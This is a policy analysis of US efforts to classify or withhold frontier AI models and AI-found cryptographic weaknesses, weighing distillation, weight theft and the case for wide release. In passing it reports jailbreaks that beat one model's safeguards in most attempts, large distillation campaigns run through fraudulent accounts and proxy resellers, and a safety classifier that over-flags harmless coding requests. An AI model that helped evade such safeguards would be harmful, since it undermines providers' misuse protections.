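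The NSA had more success with a voluntary arrangement. In 1981 a group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers let the agency see papers before publication. Some did, though they could ignore the agency's advice.

Secrecy often failed in these cases because somebody else had the same idea or copies were already in circulation. But nobody can work out a particular model's weights from library books, the way Morland worked out the bomb's design, so a rival would have to steal the file. A government might therefore keep a hosted model's weights secret for years. It would have much more trouble keeping the model's abilities exclusive, because another developer can train a different model that does the same things, as Anthropic says Zhipu did with GLM-5.3.

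### Proposals for AI secrecy

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the best-known call for a state AI programme. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. The recommendation covered funding and contracts but included no secrecy rules. However, if the government paid companies to build a model under such a programme, the model would meet the ownership condition and officials could classify it from the start.

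AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the security such a project would need. A model's weights can take up terabytes, but someone with unrestricted access could copy them easily. The article suggests fortress-like data centres modelled on the sealed rooms where defence staff handle highly classified material. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had called for similar facilities and for security clearances in a widely read 2024 essay that also forecast a secret state project. Such measures would not stop every leak. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with British and American security clearance, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb.

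Some people who want to slow AI down are also interested in classification. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. To slow AI down, the government would need to restrict dangerous training methods at home as well as keep them from China.

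These proposals would mostly apply to future projects or research. The most specific official plan, which the NSA was considering in December 2026, is also about research. It followed discoveries that the agency and the companies have not published.

### The withheld cryptographic discoveries

On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had privately told them about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

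Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They did not say how much of the work the models had done. But the tests were meant to measure the models' skill at cryptography, so AI very probably produced at least part of the findings. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards.

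Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They consulted officials on what to disclose and when. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said that questions about why the details remained secret were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The US government has therefore classified at least some of what it shared, but nobody has publicly identified a legal order that binds the companies.

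The companies say that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, which is also a reason not to publish an attack before people can upgrade. Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The companies had told the government that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power.

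*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less certain that every company had complied.

The NSA's draft rules would go beyond a pause. According to Geo News, the agency is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, a right to see significant code-breaking results first, and limits on customers' ability to use commercial models to find weaknesses in encryption. The sources did not make clear whether the rules would be mandatory or who would enforce them.

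Clearances could help the government get around the ownership condition. People who receive a clearance sign a promise to protect secrets, and a company could agree in a contract that the government controls what its cleared staff discover. Courts enforce such promises. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ordered a former CIA officer to give the government his book profits because he had published without the review he had promised, although the government did not claim the book contained secrets.

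Informal secrecy may already extend to whole models. VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examines unreleased ones more closely than the public knows. He names neither the models nor the legal grounds, so readers cannot tell whether officials issued orders or companies agreed voluntarily.

### Is formal classification better than a private request?

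Supporters of classification can point to the confusion of that week. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. Under formal classification, researchers would at least know what they may not discuss and who may see it. The classification would also have an end date, normally within ten years, or 25 for more sensitive information. The government would check the backgrounds of anyone handling the secrets, and leakers could go to prison. VandeHei notes that the companies now handle their own security.

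AI research moves too fast for years of secrecy, however. One of the sources for Geo News cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones, and complained that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. Upgrading encryption takes much longer than 90 days. The two companies plan to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027, and Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. If Chinese researchers can make the same discoveries within months, secrecy will not protect defenders until they finish upgrading. But even a few months could help protect the most important systems, and secrecy keeps the method from criminals who could not discover it themselves.

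Classification would also shut out many of the people who do this work. According to Geo News, some foreign cryptographers could lose the right to see their own research, and American companies would have to get exemptions for foreign staff or restrict important projects to Americans. There is a precedent from 1987, when the Patent Office put a secrecy order on work that three researchers in Israel had already presented in public. Officials soon withdrew the order.

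Outside experts also cannot check the withheld discoveries. By contrast, when Anthropic published a separate attack on some post-quantum mathematics on 30 November, independent cryptographers could examine it and report that it was not practical. Soghoian describes experts guessing from the NSA's guidance that the withheld work targets a widely used form of elliptic-curve encryption, which helps secure websites. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that this encryption was "broken", a word cryptographers also use for attacks too slow to be practical. Investors had no better information, and bitcoin's price plunged, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending*. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that take important systems offline.

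He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and had kept them secret to exploit them. There is no public evidence that it did. Still, the agency both breaks codes and protects them, so a right to see every finding first would let it choose between using a flaw and fixing it. In this case it urged people to upgrade, and did so sooner than the companies had expected. Representative Lori Trahan has argued that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan. Congress made a similar choice in 1946, when it gave control of atomic information to a civilian commission.

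Free speech would be the main legal obstacle. A prior restraint is an order that forbids publication in advance, and American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying private AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", and that limits on open-weight release or hosted access would be restraints too. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If so, the government could suppress a dangerous model more easily than a paper on how to train it, although a rival might learn more from the paper.

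A commercial model would be harder to classify in practice. Only people with a clearance and a need to see classified information may use it, normally in approved facilities and on approved networks, so a company could not sell a classified model to the public. It would lose the revenue that funds its next model unless the government made up the difference. Classification is therefore easier to apply to a specific discovery, or to a research model that the company never meant to sell. OpenAI's Sam Altman makes a similar distinction. In June his company objected to government control over who could use GPT-5.6, but in December he called encryption a "special case" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

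## Does withholding a model slow rival states?

Officials who restrict a model to protect the American lead assume that Chinese developers will then take longer to build one as good. That depends on how those developers catch up, because withholding a model blocks only some of the ways to do it.

### How a rival catches up

Withholding a model has the most effect on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. A model that never leaves the company is safe from this kind of copying because outside developers cannot get its answers. A model limited to trusted partners is fairly safe, as long as no partner passes on its access.

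A rival state that stole a model's weights would have the whole model at once. Withholding the model lowers this risk only a little. The company can keep copies in fewer places than if it sold the model through several cloud providers, but a spy needs to steal only one copy.

Withholding a model from customers does not stop the methods behind it from leaking through documents and people. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. Rivals can also hire researchers legally. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, made the former OpenAI researcher Shunyu Yao its chief AI scientist in December 2025.

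A rival can also do the research itself, and a developer that withholds a model but publicises it may help the rival do so. When Carlini and colleagues announced in April 2026 what Mythos Preview could do and how they had tested it, competitors learned that such capabilities were achievable and how to measure progress towards them.

### A worked example

In an illustrative case, an American company finishes a model at month 0, and a Chinese developer working alone would match it at month 8. If the company releases the model publicly, the developer can distil it and match it three months after the release.

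Suppose the company releases the model at month 2 and the rival matches it three months later, at month 5. If the company withholds the model, the rival matches it at month 8, so withholding delays the rival by three months. At the doubling rate that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February, a rival delayed by three months could complete hacking tasks about two-thirds as long as it could without the delay.

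The gain shrinks quickly if the rival has another way to catch up:

| Change to the example | Rival arrives if the model is released | Rival arrives if it is withheld | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 5 | Month 8 | 3 months |
| Leaked methods cut the rival's own research to 6 months | Month 5 | Month 6 | 1 month |
| Another company releases an equal model at month 3 | Month 5 | Month 6 | 1 month |
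| Spies steal the weights at month 4 | Month 4 | Month 4 | None |

A temporary delay can slow a rival as much as a permanent ban. If the company waits until month 3 to release, the rival loses one month, and if it waits until month 5, the rival loses all three months. Waiting longer doesn't slow the rival further, because it will finish its own research before it can finish copying.

The hardest number to estimate is how long Chinese developers would need without American models to learn from. They have had that help for years, so nobody has seen them work without it.

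### What is known about distillation

The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The company accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

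The developers mainly wanted Claude's skills in coding, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, which produces training examples of how to work through a problem. It also had Claude grade answers against criteria, and a developer can use those grades to reward a model during training.

Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training the model it meant to improve. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is the best sign in Anthropic's account that a public release helps a rival, since MiniMax evidently thought the newest model worth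 copying at once.

Anthropic did not sell Claude in China at the time, so the developers used proxy services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the service opened another. A rule that bars foreigners from a model the public can use will therefore do little against distillation unless the company gets much better at checking who its customers are.

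OpenAI has made similar accusations. It told a House committee in February 2026 that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from.

These accounts show how much Chinese developers queried American models, but not how much they learned from the answers. Anthropic, which competes with these developers, wrote that their progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but it did not publish a measurement.

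The White House made the most specific charge in July, when Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 on a large scale for its Kimi K3 model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that AI experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless", saw no evidence for them, and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joked that the company had "trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS", noting that Fable went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July.

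Xian's point rules out Moonshot having built Kimi K3 from Fable's answers, but those answers could still have made a smaller contribution. Developers can add copied answers during post-training, when they refine a model whose basic training is complete. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days in June before the government's order. If Kratsios was right, Moonshot collected useful answers despite the 18-day shutdown of Fable, but if Xian was right, there was little copying to prevent.

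### How much ability does copying transfer?

DeepSeek published one of the clearest experiments on copying a model through its answers in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained an open model with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights, on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult school mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same open model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it solved 47%. Copying closed more than three-quarters of the gap between that score and R1's.

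Copying worked less well in an older experiment. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the copies were about as good as ChatGPT, but tests showed that the copies had mostly picked up its style and improved little on tasks that the copied answers did not cover.

Both results are consistent with the view that distillation passes on the skills used in the copied answers. The student models in both experiments were small, so the results don't show how much distillation helps a company already near the frontier.

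The Decoder uses the same idea to explain why Kimi K3 looked strong overall but weak at hacking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that in Moonshot's own tests, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks and the older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. Yet it never completed the most serious kind of browser exploit. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Claude would contain few examples of that skill. If this explanation is right, a company can sell a model to everyone and still keep its most dangerous ability from copiers.

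A simpler explanation, however, is that Chinese models may do worse on difficult, unfamiliar tasks of every kind, including exploits. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes an unpublished test called PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language. Developers have no reason to make safeguards block such work, but GLM-5.2, from China's Zhipu, scored only 42%, against 80% for Mythos Preview. On published science questions, GLM-5.2 nearly matched Mythos Preview, scoring 91% to its 93%.

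### Could a rival steal the weights?

Withholding a model makes weight theft a greater concern, because a rival that cannot query the model has a stronger reason to steal it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research institute RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five levels of security. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal gangs and disloyal staff, and level 4 the ordinary operations of the most capable states. Level 5 should hold even when such a state makes the theft a top priority. They concluded that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

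A model that the United States withholds because of its military value is an obvious target for a top-priority operation, so it needs level 5 security. Companies have aimed lower. For example, the security standard Anthropic adopted for its best models in May 2025 was not meant to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

Two well-known leaks of model weights needed no hacking, because the developer had already given the weights to outsiders. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on an internet forum. In January 2024 a customer's employee leaked an early version of a model made by the French company Mistral. Partners who use a model over the internet do not receive the weights, so adding an organisation to the Mythos list creates another account that someone could misuse but no new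 copy of the model.

Little is publicly known about state theft of model weights. A spy service would not publish the weights it stole, and the victim might not notice the theft or might not disclose it. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that the weights are safe. A theft would give the rival only one version of the model, which would lose value as the American company trained the next.

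### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Later estimates vary by model and type of task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch's hacking index to GLM-5.3, Zhipu's successor to GLM-5.2.

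| Estimate | Chinese model | Tasks | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
| CAISI, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Several fields | About 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 |
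| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The two figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the result depends on the choice of tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public, so developers could not have trained for those. It then used a statistical method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points makes the odds of solving a task ten times better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving the same task were about 14 times better. CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead, but its method is harder to manipulate than a developer's choice of benchmarks.

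The gap may extend to military work. Anthropic tested models on simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks and found that open-weight models typically scored between its mid-range Sonnet models and its Mythos-class ones. Anthropic judged that the open-weight models were often capable enough to be a concern.

Most of these figures compare public releases, so they are an imperfect guide to the value of withholding models. If American companies kept all their best models private, the gap between public models would shrink even though the real lead had not changed. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn browser flaws into attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21%, the publicly available GPT-5.5 at 41%, and the restricted Mythos Preview at 57%.

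Chinese developers also had access to American models while building these ones. If they needed four to eight months to match a public model even with that access, copying probably takes longer than the three months in the worked example. Withholding a model would then delay them by less than the example suggests, unless matching it without access would also take correspondingly longer.

### How quickly did others match Mythos Preview?

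Mythos Preview is the nearest thing to a natural test, since Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and never released it to the public. OpenAI matched it that same month with GPT-5.5, which was weaker at exploits but solved 71% of CAISI's hacking puzzles to Mythos Preview's 66%. AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. OpenAI must have been building GPT-5.5 well before Anthropic's announcement, so its research was independent.

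Chinese developers took longer, although some early headlines suggested otherwise. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported on 1 July that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs. A week later, CAISI published the much lower exploit scores. Kimi K3 followed in mid-July, and UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated company attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

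Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and Baptista and Chen report that selected partners got the model first. Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 is in the same class as Mythos rests on tests that Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues describe in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). In those tests, the model could build complete exploits by itself, and simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. If the claim is right, a Chinese company needed a little over four months to reach the same class as Mythos.

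Other testers were more reserved. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 complex attacks, and it completed three at least once. Irregular had never seen an open model do so well, but the leading models still did better. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview was made public. GLM-5.3 can probably do the same kinds of things as Mythos Preview, but less reliably. If the gap held steady, Chinese models would fully catch up with Mythos Preview in October or early November.

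Chinese developers also took about four to seven months to match models that were publicly available. GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.6 after about four months, and anyone could query Opus 4.6 during that time. If withholding a model added several months to a rival's work, Mythos Preview should have taken noticeably longer to match, especially since it was such a large advance.

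The comparison has a serious flaw because only Mythos Preview was withheld. GPT-5.5 was on sale within weeks, and Fable 5, a version of Mythos, followed in June. The case resembles the row of the worked example in which another company releases an equal model. It suggests that one company gains little by withholding a model while its competitors sell theirs, but it does not show what would happen if every American developer held back at once, which only the government could arrange.

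Zhipu's explanation of its progress complicates the claim that Chinese gains come from copying. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Zhipu as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Zhipu was also not among the three companies that Anthropic accused in February. However, copied answers are most useful in post-training, so Zhipu's statement does not rule out distillation.

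### Chips as another explanation

The gap between American and Chinese AI may have more to do with computing power than with access to American models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip ban and that it had never been short of money.

The Mythos case gives this explanation some support. Neither OpenAI nor Zhipu could use Mythos Preview, yet OpenAI had a comparable model the same month and Zhipu took at least four months. Withholding affected both companies equally, so it cannot explain the difference. Chips are only one possible explanation, though, because OpenAI also had a head start in research and far more money. CAISI puts Zhipu's 2025 revenue at $105 million.

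Other evidence fits the chip explanation less well. By the British institute's measure, open models have narrowed the gap in hacking since 2025, even though the chip controls were in force throughout. Moonshot trained Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's largest model. Zhipu improved GLM-5.3 without training a new base model, and training the base model has traditionally needed more computing power than any other step.

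Smuggling could reconcile some of these facts. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American rules bar from China. If so, the controls failed, and Kimi K3 is weak evidence of what a Chinese company could do if they worked. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House's account.

Anthropic argues that distillation makes chip controls look weaker than they are, because observers mistake copied abilities for independent progress. It adds that large-scale distillation requires many advanced chips, so the controls limit copying as well as ordinary training. Anthropic has long supported chip controls and would benefit from less Chinese competition, but the argument is plausible, since a developer has to process and train on millions of collected answers.

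Chip controls also keep working after a rival has caught up. A country with fewer chips can run fewer copies of a model at once, whether it built the model, distilled it or stole the weights. Withholding can delay when China gets a model like Mythos Preview, but it doesn't affect how widely China can use one afterwards.

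## What is the national security case for releasing American models widely?

When the United States withholds a model from China, it usually withholds it from American hospitals, allied governments and independent researchers as well. Advocates of wide release argue that this harms national security more than delaying rivals by a few months helps it. They want most models released to the public through paid hosted access, open weights that anyone can download, or both.

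The Trump administration made many of these arguments before it began restricting models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose text is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), promised a "supportive environment for open models" and left developers to decide whether to release their weights. It also called for exporting American AI to every country willing to join an American-led alliance. The plan warned that frontier models might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons, but its remedy was for officials to test the models with developers.

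### Defenders need the tools

Far more people protect computer systems than attack them, and a discovery by one defender can help all the others. If a bank's engineer finds a flaw in a program that thousands of organisations use, one patch can protect everyone who installs it. A short list of trusted partners can do much of this work for popular software, but they have no reason to examine the appointment system that a regional hospital wrote for itself. An attacker might examine it, so the hospital's own staff need the model. The Action Plan makes a similar point about the owners of critical infrastructure, many of whom have little money for security and could use AI to "stay ahead of emerging threats".

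The order of 12 June against Anthropic prompted security leaders to campaign on this argument. Two days later, in an open letter organised by the security expert Alex Stamos, they asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restriction, SC Media reports. Nearly 150 had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos told Axios that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research".

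The fear has some basis, because defenders and attackers both start by asking a model to find flaws. If officials treat a correct answer as proof that a model is dangerous, developers will block such requests, and defenders will lose this help even from models that remain available. Something like this happened to Fable 5, which returned with a classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often than before.

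*FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, complains that the letter presents the models as nothing special, although many of the same people had argued the opposite nine weeks earlier. Either view is a problem for the case for release, because defenders lose little without Mythos 5 if it is ordinary, and attackers would gain from it too if it is exceptional. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, avoided this problem in comments to SC Media by assuming that adversaries already have frontier models, or slightly older ones that are almost as good, and that only defenders obey the rules. If so, a restriction takes the models away only from defenders.

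Supporters of restriction answer that the number of defenders matters less than how fast they can repair software. Maintainers were already falling behind on the flaws Anthropic reported, and more people searching would add to the backlog. Attackers can also be few and very capable. DW links American officials' concerns to foreign militaries and intelligence services, including Russia's and China's. The delay in public access may also be short. OpenAI objected that the limited launch of GPT-5.6 hurt defenders, but the public got the model 13 days later. A White House official told Axios that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

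These replies are better arguments for a delay of weeks than for an indefinite restriction. They also apply better to popular software, which a few partners can search on everyone's behalf, than to the hospital's appointment system.

A hospital could use the model through hosted access while the provider monitored for misuse. Open weights would let it search its systems without sending sensitive data to an outside company, but attackers would get the same help and the provider couldn't monitor how they used it.

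### Countries will build on somebody's models

A government that builds a tax service on one family of models adapts its software and staff training to those models, so it will probably choose the next version too. The Action Plan therefore called a failure to meet foreign demand for American AI an "unforced error" that would send countries to America's rivals. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how China benefits when its developers offer cheap open models. Wide use helps the developers improve the models, and the improvements attract more users.

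The administration's main response is the American AI Exports Program. Companies form consortia that offer foreign buyers a complete AI system, from chips and data to models, security and applications. The programme drew 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, as Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. American diplomats will promote their packages abroad, and the deals will get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering the full package.

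The U.S. Department of Commerce has been promoting AI exports while restricting them. In March, Under Secretary William Kimmitt said that American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies", according to the department's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). The department accepted applications from 1 April to 30 June, so the programme was still recruiting exporters when Lutnick cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. One of the 33 packages, from the software company Salesforce, includes AI agents that run partly on other companies' models. A foreign buyer would have to replace any of those models that the department later restricted.

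Three days after naming the consortia, the department tightened its chip rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned and meets reporting requirements. It also limits the computing power that overseas data centres can supply to Chinese companies, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

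These policies can be consistent if the aim is to sell finished AI services to friendly countries while keeping chips from China. The order against Anthropic is harder to reconcile with that aim, because it blocked the services themselves and treated Canada like China. It is also uncertain whether the export programme will win many new customers. In *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft and not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

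### The contest for users

Chinese developers are ahead in the competition for users of open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 leading open models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Lambert and Brand both work on a project that promotes American open models. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) relays later figures from Hugging Face itself. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) gives figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use both open and closed models. OpenRouter measures use in tokens, which are short pieces of text.

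| Measure | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| All downloads up to March 2025 (Lambert and Brand) | 97 million | 177 million |
| All downloads up to March 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| Downloads in six months to August 2026 (Zhang) | Over 3 billion for Alibaba's Qwen alone | 418 million for Google, 227 million for Meta |
| Use on OpenRouter, 5–11 October 2026 (Chu) | 86.74 trillion tokens | 18.97 trillion tokens |

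Zhang and Chu write for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, although their figures come from the two platforms. The download counts are not comparable, since Lambert and Brand put Qwen's total for all years up to March at only 942 million. Automated systems also inflate downloads by fetching the same model repeatedly. OpenRouter's data exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and Chu assigns about 66 trillion of the October tokens to neither country. Still, all these measures favour China, and developers increasingly build on Chinese models. Lambert and Brand found that the share of new open-model adaptations based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026.

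A supporter of restriction can accept all these numbers but argue that they have little to do with frontier models. About three-quarters of the downloads in *The ATOM Report* were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A developer who wants a small model to sort customer emails would not choose Mythos 5 even if it were available.

Price is another reason to choose Chinese models. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that businesses are sending simple tasks to cheap models, some of them Chinese, and saving expensive ones for difficult work. Open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June on Vercel, a platform for running web applications.

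The timing is also evidence against blaming the June order. Chu reports that by 11 October, Chinese models had led American ones on OpenRouter for 24 consecutive weeks, so their lead began in late April, more than six weeks before Anthropic received Lutnick's letter. Any customers that restrictions drive away are more likely to be those who want the strongest model and need to know that it will stay available.

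### Allies after the June order

Allied governments are such customers, and the June order gave them reason for doubt. It cut off hospitals and researchers in Britain along with everyone else, and the White House later asked that British testers wait for new models. An ally that had built a public service on Fable 5 would have lost it within hours, with no say in the decision and no date for its return.

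The bipartisan letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published on 18 June raised the order's effect on American competitiveness, and Democratic senators later warned that allies would turn to Chinese models.

There is little public evidence that allies have done so because of the order. The clearest moves towards domestic models came before any American order had cut off a frontier model. Hugging Face (2026) describes a South Korean programme, begun in mid-2025, that chose five companies to build competitive national models. By February 2026, three South Korean models were trending on the site at the same time. Switzerland also has a national AI initiative. These countries wanted models that they could adapt to local languages and laws and run on their own computers.

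Open American models also give allies that want more independence an alternative to China. In March 2026 South Korea announced a data-centre partnership with Reflection AI, an American start-up, that would also bring American open-weight models to the country. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) criticised the plan's approach to allies but identified a similar opportunity for Britain in the plan's support for open models.

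Officials could reply that the damage was small. The controls lasted 18 days, Anthropic's older models stayed online throughout, and a government cannot replace the AI in its public services that quickly. But because replacement takes time, any switch the order caused might not be visible yet. A government choosing a supplier for the next five years will care less about how long the June shutdown lasted than about whether it could happen again, and the Commerce Department has kept the power it claimed.

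Some in Washington may even see foreign dependence on hosted American models as useful, since it gives other countries a reason to stay on good terms with the United States. But each time the United States uses that dependence as leverage, its allies have more reason to end it.

### Sales pay for the next model

Frontier models are expensive to train, and companies recover the cost by selling access. Foreign and domestic customers therefore help pay for the American lead that officials want to protect. A company that cannot sell its best model has less money for chips and researchers, while its Chinese competitors continue to sell theirs.

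The best models matter most for this purpose. 龙 reports that Anthropic charged $5 per million output tokens for its cheap Haiku 4.5 model and up to $50 for its most expensive one. If Chinese companies take over routine work with cheap open models, American developers will depend more on difficult tasks for which customers still pay a high price.

Even a short delay can be costly because a model does not stay ahead for long. Suppose a developer can charge a high price for a new model for six months before a competitor matches it. If the competitor keeps working during the delay, a 30-day wait takes away about a sixth of that period, and an 18-day shutdown takes away about a tenth.

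However, this arithmetic overstates the loss. Many customers will use the company's older model while they wait, and trusted partners may pay for the new one. The company's engineers can also use a withheld model to build its successor. If the government delayed every American developer equally, none would lose customers to another, although Chinese developers could still benefit. The argument is therefore stronger against long or selective restrictions than against a brief review that applies to every developer.

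Revenue is a weak reason to release open weights, because a developer cannot charge for each copy once people can share the model freely. Open release can still make money for a company that sells something else. Nvidia, which Hugging Face calls the strongest contributor among large technology companies, gives away models that customers can run on the chips it sells.

### Public use finds faults that testers miss

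Testers can try only a small part of what customers will do with a model. Customers bring old software, unusual languages and long projects that nobody included in a test. For example, testing before Fable 5's launch missed a jailbreak that Amazon reported within two days of the launch. Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the technique.

Supporters of restriction can argue from the same case that more outside testing before release would catch some of the faults that customers now find, without giving the same chance to attackers, who have no reason to report the jailbreaks they discover. Amazon was a close partner of Anthropic, so Amazon's researchers could have looked for weaknesses before the model's release, as Britain's AI Security Institute did.

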